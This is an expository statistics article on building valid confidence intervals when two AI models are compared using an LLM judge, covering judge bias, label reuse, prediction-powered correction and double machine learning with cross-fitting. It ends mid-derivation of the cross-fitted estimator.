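# Cross-fitting and confidence intervals for comparing AI models scored by a learned judge

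## The comparison, the judge and what the interval should cover

Developers and researchers compare AI models by giving them the same tasks and scoring the answers. A computer can score tasks with checkable results, such as writing a program that must pass a set of tests. For open-ended answers, human readers are slow and expensive, so evaluators often use another large language model (LLM) instead. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues studied this practice systematically and called it "LLM-as-a-judge" in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. But most of the judges tested favoured whichever answer came first, and padding an answer with repetition could win it a better verdict.

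Evaluators therefore also collect some human labels to improve the judge and to check it. They often use the same labels for both, which makes the judge look better in the check than it is. Cross-fitting is a statistical technique for using each label for both purposes without that distortion. Whether it yields trustworthy error bars on the difference between two models depends on several conditions, and the first step is to define exactly what the error bars should cover.

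### Two models, one set of items

Models A and B receive the same items, where an item is one prompt or task. A judge scores every answer. The judge can be any model, classifier or prompted language model that scores outputs in place of a human or a test. On a small random subset of items, humans or tests also score both answers, and these scores are the reference labels, the ones the evaluator cares about. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) explain that the small labelled set alone gives a noisy estimate, while the large judge-scored set alone gives a biased one.

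For item $i$, $Y_i^A$ and $Y_i^B$ are the reference labels for the two models' answers, and $D_i = Y_i^A - Y_i^B$ is their difference. With right-or-wrong grading, $D_i$ is 1 when only A is right, −1 when only B is right and 0 otherwise. A hat marks the judge's version, so $\hat D_i = \hat Y_i^A - \hat Y_i^B$. The labelled set has $n$ items, and the unlabelled set, which has only judge scores, has $N$. Each labelled item needs reference labels for both models' answers because $D_i$ is computed from both.

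### Three differences that are easy to confuse

The usual target is the paired difference over a population of items:

$$\theta = E[D_i],$$

where $E$ means the average over the population from which the items came. A firm choosing between two chatbots on 500 of last month's support tickets wants to know which will do better on next month's. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, puts this on a formal footing by treating the questions in a benchmark as random draws from a much larger, unseen "super-population" of questions.

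A second quantity is the average of $D_i$ over the items in the benchmark. If humans labelled every answer, the evaluator would know this average exactly. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), develop separate methods for the two targets. NIST calls accuracy on the fixed set of questions "benchmark accuracy" and accuracy on the wider universe of similar questions "generalized accuracy". NIST's announcement, *New Report*, notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Either target is legitimate, but each needs its own interval. An interval for the wider population also requires the benchmark items to be representative, which a formula cannot ensure.

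The third quantity is $\theta_{\text{judge}} = E[\hat D_i]$, the difference that judge scores alone would give with unlimited items. For a judge that marks answers right or wrong, the gap between $\theta_{\text{judge}}$ and $\theta$ has a simple form. Let the judge accept a fraction $q_1$ of right answers and reject a fraction $q_0$ of wrong ones. A model with true accuracy $a$ then gets an average judge score of

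$$(q_0 + q_1 - 1)\,a + (1 - q_0).$$

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, illustrate this with a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. It overrates any model whose true accuracy is below 75% and underrates any model above that. Subtracting the expression for B from the one for A cancels the constant and leaves the true difference multiplied by $q_0 + q_1 - 1$, a measure of judge quality known as Youden's J. Here J is 0.6, so a true lead of 5 percentage points becomes 3. This assumes the judge has the same error rates on both models. If the rates differ, even the sign of the measured difference can be wrong.

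*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) gives a synthetic example of the less mild case. An interview-practice app gives written feedback under two prompts, one of which asks for plain writing. A judge scores the feedback from 60 sessions, with a maximum score of 25. The plain-writing prompt is truly better by 1.5 points, but it produces shorter text, and the judge gives longer text higher scores. From the judge scores alone, plain writing comes out 0.08 points worse, with a 95% interval from −1.15 to 0.98. That interval is valid for $\theta_{\text{judge}}$, but it excludes the true difference of 1.5. A correction based on human labels for 15 sessions moves the estimate to 1.43, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32.

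### Standard errors, intervals and coverage

Scores vary from item to item, so a new sample of items would give a somewhat different average. The standard error measures how far a sample average typically falls from the population average. For $m$ independent items whose scores have standard deviation $s$ (their typical spread), it is $s/\sqrt{m}$. *HumanEval*, a programming benchmark, has 164 questions. A model that solves half of them has a standard error of about 4 percentage points (*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, 2025), and halving that error would take four times as many questions.

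A 95% confidence interval is usually the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which for the *HumanEval* model means roughly 42% to 58%. In a comparison, the standard error should come from the differences $D_i$ themselves. Their variance (the square of the standard deviation) is

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y^A) + \mathrm{Var}(Y^B) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(Y^A, Y^B),$$

and the covariance is positive when the two models tend to find the same items hard. If the two sets of scores are equally variable and have a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance compared with treating them as unrelated. Miller calls this a "free" gain.

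The 95% in a 95% confidence interval describes the procedure that produces it. If the whole comparison were repeated a thousand times with fresh items, about 950 of the intervals should contain $\theta$. The share that do is called the coverage, and it can fall below 95% even with perfect scoring. Arawjo took 120 support tickets with known answers, drew 20 at a time and compared eight prompts using the bootstrap, a popular method that builds intervals by resampling the items. The intervals were meant to have 95% coverage but contained the true difference on only 88% of draws.

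The standard error formula assumes independence, meaning that knowing how far one item's score is from the average doesn't help predict how far another's will be. Ten questions about one passage break this assumption, because a model that misreads the passage may miss all ten. On *DROP*, a reading benchmark with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller got a standard error of 0.44 with the ordinary formula and 1.34 with one that accounts for the shared passages.

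Exchangeability is a weaker condition. It requires only that shuffling the order of the observations leaves their joint distribution unchanged. An evaluator who labels 200 items at random can treat them as exchangeable with the rest. This fails if the evaluator labels the first 200 items in a file sorted from easy to hard, and the judge's errors on those items may then be a poor guide to its errors on the hard ones. Exchangeable observations can still be dependent. If someone picks one judge prompt at random and uses it for every item, the order of the items doesn't matter, but a lenient prompt raises all the scores together.

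### Why more items can make the interval worse

A naive interval treats judge scores as if they were reference labels. Its width shrinks as $N$ grows, while its centre settles on $\theta_{\text{judge}}$. Take the judge above, with a true lead of 5 points and a judged lead of 3, and suppose the judge's verdicts on A and B differ on a quarter of the items, which makes the standard deviation of $\hat D_i$ about 0.5. The normal approximation then gives these figures:

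| Items | Standard error (points) | Interval (points) | Coverage of the true lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 | estimate ± 9.8 | 93% |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | estimate ± 3.1 | 76% |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | estimate ± 1.0 | 2% |

The 2-point bias is small compared with the width of the interval at 100 items, but at 10,000 items the evaluator has a precise estimate of the wrong number. The simulations in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) show the same pattern when a ranking method ignores differences in reliability between judges. Error from the choice of judge and prompt also does not average out over items. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026), intervals from a single judge and prompt covered the average over a panel of judges and prompts only 78% of the time at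 2,000 comparisons.

Good agreement between a judge and human raters does not rule out false findings. Arawjo had six language models score 860 real student essays on four topics and averaged their scores. On a labelled sample, agreement with human raters reached a weighted kappa of 0.66 (1 is perfect), which by convention counts as "substantial". A standard test found a significant difference between topics in the judge scores (p = 0.00019) but not in the human scores for the same essays (p = 0.47). The judges had overrated one topic by 0.15 points on a five-point scale. An error that small barely lowers an agreement statistic, but over hundreds of essays it was enough to produce a false finding.

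### How a judge gets learned from the evaluation items

An evaluator can correct for judge bias by measuring it on the labelled items. In prediction-powered inference, which Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) survey in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, the evaluator averages the judge's scores on the unlabelled items, then adds the average of reference label minus judge score on the labelled ones. If the judge is fixed beforehand and the labelled items are picked at random, this works however poor the judge is, and a bad judge only makes the interval wider. A judge is fixed beforehand if nothing about it depends on the labels used in the correction, as with an off-the-shelf model whose prompt was written before anyone saw those labels, or a judge tuned on separate items.

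Evaluators can break that condition in more ways than they may notice. The obvious one is fine-tuning, which adjusts a model's weights to make its scores match the reference labels. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), a study of 42 judges on Indian-language benchmarks, took the standard precaution of training its fine-tuned judges on questions that were not in the evaluation set.

A lighter approach is to fit a calibration map, which predicts reference labels from raw judge scores, without changing the language model. If 70% of the answers that the judge scored 8 out of 10 were right, the map sends 8 to 0.7. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) studies such maps with the judge and the answers held fixed. Chen and colleagues show that the most precise correction uses the average reference label at each judge score, which the evaluator has to estimate from labelled items.

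Prompts and rubrics can also be fitted to the human labels, though less obviously. Researchers typically choose the prompt, rating scale and judge model by intuition, according to *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026). These choices aren't fitted to the labels if researchers make them before seeing the labels. But someone who reads the cases where the judge and humans disagree, then rewords the prompt to fix them, has trained the judge on those cases by hand. Arawjo counts even such informal tweaks as cheating and likens them to p-hacking, which means trying analyses until one comes out significant.

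Few-shot examples, the worked examples placed in a judge's prompt, are another route. They can make a judge more consistent. In the 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 gave the same verdict after the two answers swapped places in 65.0% of cases without examples and 77.5% with three. But examples can also distort scores. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) reports an experiment that kept the answers fixed and changed only the balance of "Yes" and "No" verdicts among the examples. A skew towards "Yes" inflated measured accuracy by 26.8 points on one benchmark and 15.6 on another. An evaluator who tries several sets of examples and keeps the one that best matches the labels is therefore fitting a very flexible judge to those labels.

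Finally, an evaluator can run several judges and keep the best. Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested ten judges and found that the choice of judge model was the largest source of variation in their results. Evaluators tend to reuse the same labels when they change judges. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, notes that practitioner guides recommend rerunning an evaluation on the same human-labelled data whenever the judge changes.

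These routes surely differ in how much damage they do, since fine-tuning can adjust millions of numbers and choosing among three judges sets only one. In all of them, a judge shaped by a set of labels will usually match those labels better than new ones, so the measured gap between judge and labels is too small. A judge that had memorised the labelled items would show no gap on them, and the correction would be zero however large its errors on other items. Song and colleagues call this reuse of labels "double-dipping". The simplest fix is to tune the judge on one part of the labelled set and correct with the other, but Zrnic and Candès (2023), in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, object that this wastes labels, because the training part drops out of the estimate.

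### The question

Three separate problems can therefore make the interval unreliable. Judge bias is a gap between $\theta_{\text{judge}}$ and $\theta$, and it can be large even if the judge was trained without any labels. Overfitting from reuse makes the judge's errors smaller on the labelled items than on other items. Dependence between observations, as with the *DROP* passages, makes the standard error too small even when every score is correct. Fixing one of these problems may not fix the others.

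Cross-fitting addresses reuse by scoring each labelled item with a judge fitted without that item's label. The evaluator splits the labelled items into groups called folds, fits the judge on all folds but one, scores the left-out fold, and repeats this for every fold. Double machine learning, the theory behind the technique, combines cross-fitting with orthogonal scores, which are estimating formulas that small errors in the judge barely affect. Suppose an evaluator does all this, uses the reference labels to correct the judge's average difference, and reports the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Does that interval contain $\theta$ in 95% of repeated evaluations, each with new items, new labels and a newly fitted judge? What must be true of the judge, the items and the two models for it to do so?

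## Double machine learning: orthogonal scores and cross-fitting

Double machine learning comes from econometrics. Economists often want a single number, such as the effect of a policy, but to get it they must first estimate complicated functions that don't otherwise interest them. *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters* (Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues, 2016; journal version 2018) showed how to estimate those functions with machine learning and still get a trustworthy confidence interval for the number. The method combines a type of estimating formula that the statistician Jerzy Neyman introduced in 1959 with sample splitting, which statisticians had been using on similar problems since around 1980. In an LLM evaluation, the number is model A's lead over model B and the complicated function is the judge, but the method is easier to learn from the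 economists' example.

### The average treatment effect

Some American employers offer a 401(k), a retirement savings plan with tax advantages. Suppose an economist wants to know how much being eligible for one adds to a person's savings. For each of $n$ people the data contain an outcome $Y$ (net financial assets), a treatment $T$ (1 if eligible, 0 if not) and a set of background facts $X$, such as age, income and education. Comparing the two groups' average savings would mislead if people with higher incomes were also more likely to work for firms with a plan. The economist therefore needs two functions:

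$$g_0(t, X) = E[Y \mid T = t, X], \qquad e_0(X) = P(T = 1 \mid X).$$

The outcome function $g_0$ gives the average savings of people with background $X$, with or without eligibility. The propensity score $e_0$ gives the chance that such a person is eligible. The target is the average treatment effect,

$$\theta_0 = E[g_0(1, X) - g_0(0, X)].$$

This is a causal effect only if eligibility is as good as random among people with the same $X$, and if everyone has some chance of being eligible and some chance of being ineligible. Machine learning cannot make either condition hold. In *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning*, Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2026) stress that the method becomes useful only after the researcher has defined the target and understood the assumptions that link it to the data.

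Both $g_0$ and $e_0$ are unknown nuisance functions. Training a flexible learner, such as a random forest or a neural network, to predict savings and then averaging $\hat g(1, X_i) - \hat g(0, X_i)$ over the sample has two weaknesses. Flexible learners regularise, meaning that they smooth or shrink their predictions to make them more stable, and this biases the estimate. They also overfit, so their errors on the people in the training data differ from their errors on anyone else.

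### Moment conditions and orthogonality

Double machine learning begins by writing the target as the solution of an equation, called a moment condition:

$$E[\psi(W; \theta_0, \eta_0)] = 0.$$

Here $W = (Y, T, X)$ is one person's data and $\eta$ is the pair of nuisance functions $(g, e)$. Statisticians call the function $\psi$ a score, meaning an estimating formula, which is unrelated to the scores a judge gives. To get an estimate, the researcher replaces the population average with the sample average, plugs in $\hat\eta$ and solves for $\theta$.

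Several formulas satisfy the condition for the same target. Regression adjustment is the obvious plan from above, with $\psi = g(1,X) - g(0,X) - \theta$. Inverse-probability weighting does without the outcome function:

$$\psi = \frac{TY}{e(X)} - \frac{(1-T)Y}{1-e(X)} - \theta.$$

If people of a certain background have a one-in-four chance of being eligible, each eligible person among them counts four times, once for themselves and three times for similar people who were not eligible. The augmented version (AIPW) combines the two:

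$$\psi = g(1,X) - g(0,X) + \frac{T\,(Y - g(1,X))}{e(X)} - \frac{(1-T)\,(Y - g(0,X))}{1-e(X)} - \theta.$$

The formula starts from the learner's predictions and adds the learner's observed errors, weighted to represent everybody. It goes back to 1995 work by Robins and Rotnitzky on averages with missing data. An evaluator with reference labels for only some items also has a missing-data problem.

All three formulas give the right answer when the nuisance functions are exactly right. They differ in what happens when the functions are slightly wrong. A score is Neyman orthogonal if

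$$\frac{\partial}{\partial r}\, E\big[\psi(W; \theta_0, \eta_0 + r(\eta - \eta_0))\big]\Big|_{r=0} = 0$$

for every candidate $\eta$ near the truth. In words, take a small step of size $r$ away from the true functions in any direction, and the expected score does not change to first order.

Regression adjustment fails this test. If $g$ is wrong by $r\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is any function of $T$ and $X$, the expected score moves by $r\,E[\Delta(1,X) - \Delta(0,X)]$, which is generally not zero. In the half of the AIPW formula that deals with eligible people, the same error enters twice, as $r\Delta(1,X)$ in the prediction and as $-r\Delta(1,X)\,T/e_0(X)$ in the correction. Among people with the same $X$, $T$ averages $e_0(X)$, so the two terms cancel on average. A small error in $e$ changes only the weight on $Y - g_0(1,X)$, which averages zero among eligible people with the same $X$, so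 it has no first-order effect either.

What survives is a product. For any fixed $g$ and $e$, the bias of the eligible half is exactly

$$E\left[\frac{(g(1,X) - g_0(1,X))\,(e(X) - e_0(X))}{e(X)}\right].$$

Suppose $g$ is \$1,000 too high for everyone and $e$ is 0.55 where the truth is 0.50. Regression adjustment overstates the average savings of eligible people by the full \$1,000. AIPW overstates them by about \$91. Inverse-probability weighting understates them by 9%, or about \$1,800 if the true average is \$20,000. If either function is exactly right, the AIPW bias is zero, so statisticians also call the formula "doubly robust". The "double" in double machine learning refers to the two things the researcher trains learners to predict, the outcome and the treatment.

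### Three parts of the error

Orthogonality alone does not guarantee a good interval. To see why, write $M_n(\eta)$ for the average over the sample of the AIPW formula without its final $-\theta$, and $M(\eta)$ for the same average over the whole population. The estimate is $\hat\theta = M_n(\hat\eta)$, the truth is $\theta_0 = M(\eta_0)$, and the difference splits exactly into three parts:

$$\hat\theta - \theta_0 = \underbrace{M_n(\eta_0) - M(\eta_0)}_{\text{sampling noise}} + \underbrace{[M_n(\hat\eta) - M_n(\eta_0)] - [M(\hat\eta) - M(\eta_0)]}_{\text{overfitting term}} + \underbrace{M(\hat\eta) - M(\eta_0)}_{\text{bias}}.$$

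*Predictive Performance Comparison of Decision Policies Under Confounding* (2024) works through the same algebra for comparing decision rules.

Sampling noise would remain even if the researcher knew the true functions. It is an average of independent terms, so it is approximately normal and of order $1/\sqrt{n}$, and the standard error measures it correctly. The interval is valid if the other two parts are small by comparison.

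The overfitting term compares the effect of using $\hat\eta$ instead of $\eta_0$ in the sample with its effect in the population. The two can differ a lot if the learner trained on the same people. Chernozhukov and colleagues construct an example in a simpler regression model, where the learner's prediction for each training observation is the true value plus a small step towards that observation's own outcome:

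$$\hat g(X_i) = g_0(X_i) + \frac{Y_i - g_0(X_i)}{n^{1/2-\epsilon}}.$$

With $n = 10{,}000$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the step covers only 2.5% of the distance. By the usual standards this is an excellent learner, because its errors shrink almost as fast as possible as $n$ grows. Yet relative to the sampling noise, the overfitting term grows without limit, in proportion to $n^{\epsilon}$, because each error, though tiny, is in the direction of its own observation, so the errors don't average out.

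Sample splitting breaks this link. If the learner trained on other people, we can treat $\hat\eta$ as a fixed function when we apply it to the people in the left-out fold. The overfitting term is then an average of independent quantities with mean zero, whose variance shrinks as $\hat\eta$ approaches $\eta_0$. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity can be far from its mean, shows that the term is negligible next to $1/\sqrt{n}$. *On Doubly Robust Inference for Double Machine Learning in Semiparametric Regression* (2021) gives this argument. The argument requires $\hat\eta$ to converge to $\eta_0$, but it allows any rate of convergence and any kind of learner.

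*Semiparametric doubly robust targeted double machine learning* (2022), a review, explains that the older way to control this term is to assume that the learner can only produce fairly simple functions. The formal assumption, a Donsker condition, rules out even a linear model if the number of variables grows with the sample. Splitting can therefore allow much richer models. In one problem that Chernozhukov and colleagues discuss, theory for the lasso, a regression method that keeps only the most useful variables, required the number of relevant variables to be far below $\sqrt{n}$ without splitting, but only far below $n$ with it. With 10,000 observations, that means far below 100 without splitting and far below 10,000 with it.

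The bias $M(\hat\eta) - M(\eta_0)$ averages the errors from the estimated functions over the whole population, so it doesn't depend on which people the learner trained on. A learner that smooths too much does so for new people as well. Only the choice of score can reduce this bias. With regression adjustment, the bias is as large as the average error in $\hat g$. An orthogonal score removes that first-order part and leaves a second-order bias, the product in the formula above.

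### How good the learners must be

The second-order bias still has to be small next to the sampling noise. Write $\lVert \hat g - g_0 \rVert$ for the typical (root-mean-square) error of $\hat g$, and likewise for $\hat e$. The product-rate condition is that

$$\lVert \hat g - g_0 \rVert \times \lVert \hat e - e_0 \rVert$$

shrinks faster than $n^{-1/2}$.

If both errors shrink at the rate $n^{-1/4}$, their product shrinks at $n^{-1/2}$. The rate $n^{-1/4}$ is slow for a learner, since halving the error takes 16 times as much data, compared with four times for an ordinary average. At $n = 10{,}000$, $n^{-1/4}$ is 0.1 and $n^{-1/2}$ is 0.01, so each function can be ten times less accurate than the final estimate. With a score that isn't orthogonal, errors of 0.1 in $\hat g$ could leave a bias ten times the standard error. Even with an orthogonal score, learners that only just reach $n^{-1/4}$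 give an estimate whose error is of order $n^{-1/2}$ but whose bias may be as large as its standard error. A valid interval therefore needs learners that are at least slightly faster.

A good estimate of one function can also compensate for a poor estimate of the other. In a randomised experiment the experimenter sets $e_0$, so the second-order bias is exactly zero and $\hat g$ only has to converge, however slowly. The same is true when an evaluator picks the items to label at random.

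Outside that case, researchers have to assume that the condition holds. *Doubly-robust inference and optimality in structure-agnostic models with smoothness* (2024) proves that if bounds on the two errors are all a researcher can assume, no estimator can be guaranteed to do better than their product. The learners may also not be accurate enough. Ahrens and colleagues write that no known method reaches $n^{-1/4}$ for a complicated function of many variables with no simplifying structure, and that many existing guarantees don't apply to standard software with default settings. Researchers can at least compare learners by their errors on the left-out folds, which cross-fitting already produces.

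### The algorithm

Cross-fitting rotates the folds to avoid the waste of a single split. For the average treatment effect, Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues (2017), in *Double/Debiased/Neyman Machine Learning of Treatment Effects*, give the procedure in a form that comes down to these steps:

1. Divide the $n$ observations at random into $K$ folds of equal size.
2. For each fold $k$, train the learners on all the observations outside it. This gives $\hat g_{-k}$ and $\hat e_{-k}$.
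3. For each observation $i$ in fold $k$, use these functions to compute

$$\hat\varphi_i = \hat g_{-k}(1,X_i) - \hat g_{-k}(0,X_i) + \frac{T_i\,(Y_i - \hat g_{-k}(1,X_i))}{\hat e_{-k}(X_i)} - \frac{(1-T_i)\,(Y_i - \hat g_{-k}(0,X_i))}{1-\hat e_{-k}(X_i)}.$$

4. Average all $n$ values to get the estimate $\hat\theta$.
5. Compute $\hat\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (\hat\varphi_i - \hat\theta)^2$. The standard error is $\hat\sigma/\sqrt{n}$.
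6. Report $\hat\theta \pm 1.96\,\hat\sigma/\sqrt{n}$ as the 95% interval.

With 1,000 observations and five folds, the researcher trains each learner five times, each time on 800 observations, and applies each trained version to the other 200. Cross-prediction, which Zrnic and Candès proposed to avoid wasting labels, uses the folds in the same way.

The standard error in step 5 is the one the researcher would compute if $g_0$ and $e_0$ were known. Under the conditions above, it needs no adjustment for having estimated them, because the overfitting term and the second-order bias both vanish faster than the sampling noise. This is a large-sample result, and it doesn't specify how large the sample must be. The proof also requires the propensity score to stay away from 0 and 1. An eligible person who had a 1% chance of being eligible gets a weight of 100, and a few such people can dominate the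 average. The 2017 paper trimmed estimated propensities at 0.01 and 0.99 in its analysis of 401(k) data.

The number of folds makes no difference in the large-sample theory but can matter in practice, since more folds leave more data for training. Four or five folds worked better than two in the 2016 paper's examples and simulations. In *ddml*, which describes a software package for the method, Ahrens, Hansen and colleagues (2023) suggest five as a baseline and advise keeping whole clusters of related observations in the same fold. Using one observation per fold removes the randomness of the split, but the standard proof then no longer applies, according to *Improving reproducibility by controlling random seed stability in machine learning based estimation* (2026).

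### Coverage with and without each ingredient

Ahrens and colleagues tested how much each ingredient matters in a simulation built on the 401(k) question. They fitted random forests to data on 9,915 people and treated the fitted functions as the truth, which made the true effect about \$6,889. Then they drew new eligibility and savings for the same people 10,000 times and applied each formula with and without ten-fold cross-fitting, always using random forests as the learners. The intervals were meant to cover the true effect 95% of the time.

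| Formula | Orthogonal | Cross-fitted | Bias (\$) | Standard deviation (\$) | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIPW | yes | yes | 47 | 627 | 0.945 |
| AIPW | yes | no | 142 | 619 | 0.911 |
| Regression adjustment | no | yes | 595 | 606 | 0.834 |
| Inverse-probability weighting | no | yes | 756 | 842 | 0.851 |
| Regression adjustment | no | no | 644 | 605 | 0.815 |
| Inverse-probability weighting | no | no | 747 | 837 | 0.853 |

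Splitting alone does not restore coverage. It lowered the bias of regression adjustment only from \$644 to \$595 and did not help inverse-probability weighting. The remaining bias explains almost all of the poor coverage. If a normally distributed estimate is centred one standard deviation from the truth, its intervals cover the truth about 83% of the time, and cross-fitted regression adjustment had a bias of that size. The comparison even favours the two non-orthogonal formulas, because their intervals use the true standard deviation from the simulation, which no researcher would have, while the AIPW intervals use standard errors estimated from each sample.

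Dropping cross-fitting from AIPW did less damage, and of a different kind. Coverage fell to 0.911, mostly because the standard errors were too small. The bias of \$142 is less than a quarter of a standard deviation, and coverage would have been 0.945 with the true standard deviation. The standard errors are probably too small because a forest predicts the savings of people in its own training data too well, which shrinks their residuals and therefore $\hat\sigma$.

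Cross-fitting is sometimes more important than orthogonality. Another simulation in the same paper concerns instrumental variables, a way to estimate an effect when hidden factors influence both treatment and outcome. The researcher finds instruments, variables that shift the treatment and affect the outcome only through it, and uses only the part of the treatment that they predict. The simulated data had 1,000 observations and 200 instruments, of which only six carried any signal, and the true effect was zero. Every formula tested was orthogonal. With boosted trees (many small decision trees added together) as the learner and no cross-fitting, the estimates centred on 0.37 with a standard deviation of 0.04, and none of the 1,000 intervals contained the true effect. The trees had fitted the treatment so closely that their predictions included the influence of the hidden factors, which the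 instruments were meant to remove. Five-fold cross-fitting raised the coverage to 0.959.

Overfitting can therefore lower an interval's coverage by a few percentage points or reduce it to zero, depending on how closely the learner fits its own training data.

### Stable learners that need no splitting

A learner that hardly reacts to any single observation cannot overfit much to it. Chen, Syrgkanis and Austern (2022) prove a version of this in *Debiased Machine Learning without Sample-Splitting for Stable Estimators*. They measure how far a learner's predictions move when one training observation is replaced with a fresh draw from the same population and the learner is retrained. If the typical movement shrinks faster than $n^{-1/2}$, the overfitting term vanishes without any splitting, provided the score is orthogonal and the learners are accurate enough. Intuitively, if each observation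 shifts its own term by at most some amount, the average of the $n$ terms shifts by at most the same amount, which is harmless if it is well below the sampling noise. They also construct a case in which the movement is exactly of order $n^{-1/2}$ and the result fails, so the threshold cannot be relaxed in general.

Bagging gives learners this property. It trains many copies of a learner on random subsamples of size $m$ and averages their predictions. Any one observation appears in only a fraction $m/n$ of the subsamples, so its influence is of that order, which is below $n^{-1/2}$ when $m$ is well below $\sqrt{n}$. The simulations used a learner that simply copies the outcome of the most similar training observation. With 1,000 observations and one background variable, the 95% intervals had this coverage:

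| Subsample size | No splitting | Two-fold cross-fitting |
|---|---|---|
| about 30 | 0.946 | 0.922 |
| about 530 | 0.883 | 0.849 |
| 1,000 (all the data) | 0.000 | 0.817 |

In the last row, every observation's nearest neighbour is itself, so the learner reproduces the training data perfectly, every residual is zero, and the effect cannot be estimated. A judge that has memorised its labelled items fails in the same way. Cross-fitting prevents this failure, but coverage is still far below 95%. A single neighbour's outcome is noisy however large the sample is, so the learner never converges to the true function.

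With small subsamples, reusing all the data did better than cross-fitting, especially in small samples. At 50 observations, coverage was 0.917 without splitting and 0.866 with it. Two-fold cross-fitting trains each learner on only half the data, and Chen, Syrgkanis and Austern suggest that its standard errors also miss the variation that the random split adds.

A learner that uses only 30 observations at a time is stable, but it learns slowly because it can't pick up much detail. For the nearest-neighbour learner, the theory guarantees both enough stability and enough accuracy only when the background variables have fewer than two effective dimensions. With ten background variables, 1,000 observations and small-subsample random forests, coverage was 0.910 without splitting and 0.896 with it. *Cross-Fitting-Free Debiased Machine Learning with Multiway Dependence* (2026) extends the research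 on doing without cross-fitting to data in which observations depend on one another in several overlapping ways. But such results exist for relatively few learners, so for a fine-tuned language model, splitting is safer unless someone has established that the training procedure is stable enough.

### Repeating the split

Two researchers who use cross-fitting on the same data with the same code can get different answers because they split the data differently. The difference vanishes in large samples but can be noticeable in small ones. In a study of how a hospital stay affects people's medical spending, Ahrens and colleagues estimated one effect from 404 households using five different random splits. The estimates ranged from \$3,204 to \$3,486, a spread of about 30% of the standard error. That wasn't enough to change the conclusion, but in a closer case a researcher could keep trying splits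 until one gave a significant result.

The standard remedy is to repeat the whole procedure $S$ times with new random folds and report the median estimate. Its standard error combines the usual uncertainty with the spread across splits:

$$\sqrt{\operatorname{median}_s\left\{ \hat{se}_s^2 + (\hat\theta_s - \hat\theta_{\text{median}})^2 \right\}}.$$

Suppose three splits give leads of 4.0, 5.0 and 6.5 points, each with a standard error of 2. The median estimate is 5.0. The three values inside the braces are 5, 4 and 6.25, so the standard error is the square root of 5, or about 2.2. Chernozhukov and colleagues prefer the median to the mean because one extreme split can't change it much, although there seems to be no formal argument for either in small samples. When they used 100 splits to reanalyse an experiment with cash bonuses for unemployed people who found work, the adjustment made no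 practical difference.

Many learners also have their own randomness, such as a neural network's starting weights, so the estimate can change even when the folds stay the same. *Improving reproducibility by controlling random seed stability in machine learning based estimation* proposes cross-bagging to remove the variation from both the folds and the learners. Repeating the analysis with different splits does not remove a bias that every split shares, but it is a useful check because estimates that vary widely between splits suggest that the learners are unstable or that the sample is too small for the normal approximation behind the interval.

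## The cross-fitted estimator for a difference between two models

A comparison scored by a learned judge has much the same structure as the 401(k) problem. The outcome is the reference difference $D_i$, which the evaluator sees only on the labelled items. The judge's difference $\hat D_i$ is a prediction of that outcome. The counterpart of the propensity score is the chance that an item gets reference labels. Evaluators usually set that chance themselves, which gives them an advantage over economists.

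### Out-of-fold scores still contain the judge's bias

Suppose the evaluator cross-fits the judge on the labelled items with $K$ equal folds, and write $\hat D^{(-k)}$ for the judge difference from the version fitted without fold $k$. An obvious estimate of A's lead is the average of these differences over items that the judge did not train on. But on such an item the expected judge difference is

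$$E[\hat D^{(-k)}] = \theta + b_k, \qquad b_k = E[\hat D^{(-k)} - D],$$

where $b_k$ is that version's mean error. Cross-fitting makes the judge's errors on labelled items representative of its errors on new ones, but it doesn't make them average zero. A judge that overrates long answers also overrates long answers it has never seen. If A writes longer answers than B, $b_k$ is likely to be positive however carefully the evaluator forms the folds. Regression adjustment had the same weakness in the 401(k) simulation, where cross-fitting left most of its bias in place.

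Calibrating a judge can shrink its mean error, but only for the quantity the evaluator calibrated it to. In *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), an audit of LLM judges on occupational tasks, a straight-line calibration map reduced the median error in the average rating from 1.2 points to about 0.001. But the estimated share of acceptable answers, those rated 7 or higher, was still off by a median of 11.6 percentage points and by 39.6 in the worst case. Calibration also estimates the mean error from a limited number of labels, so an interval computed from the unlabelled items alone leaves out the noise in that estimate.

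### Adding the correction term

The remedy is to measure the mean error on the labelled items, using judge versions that did not train on them, and subtract it:

$$\hat\theta = \underbrace{\frac{1}{KN}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\hat D_j^{(-k)}}_{\text{judge difference, unlabelled items}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{i\in I_k}\left(D_i-\hat D_i^{(-k)}\right)}_{\text{correction term}}.$$

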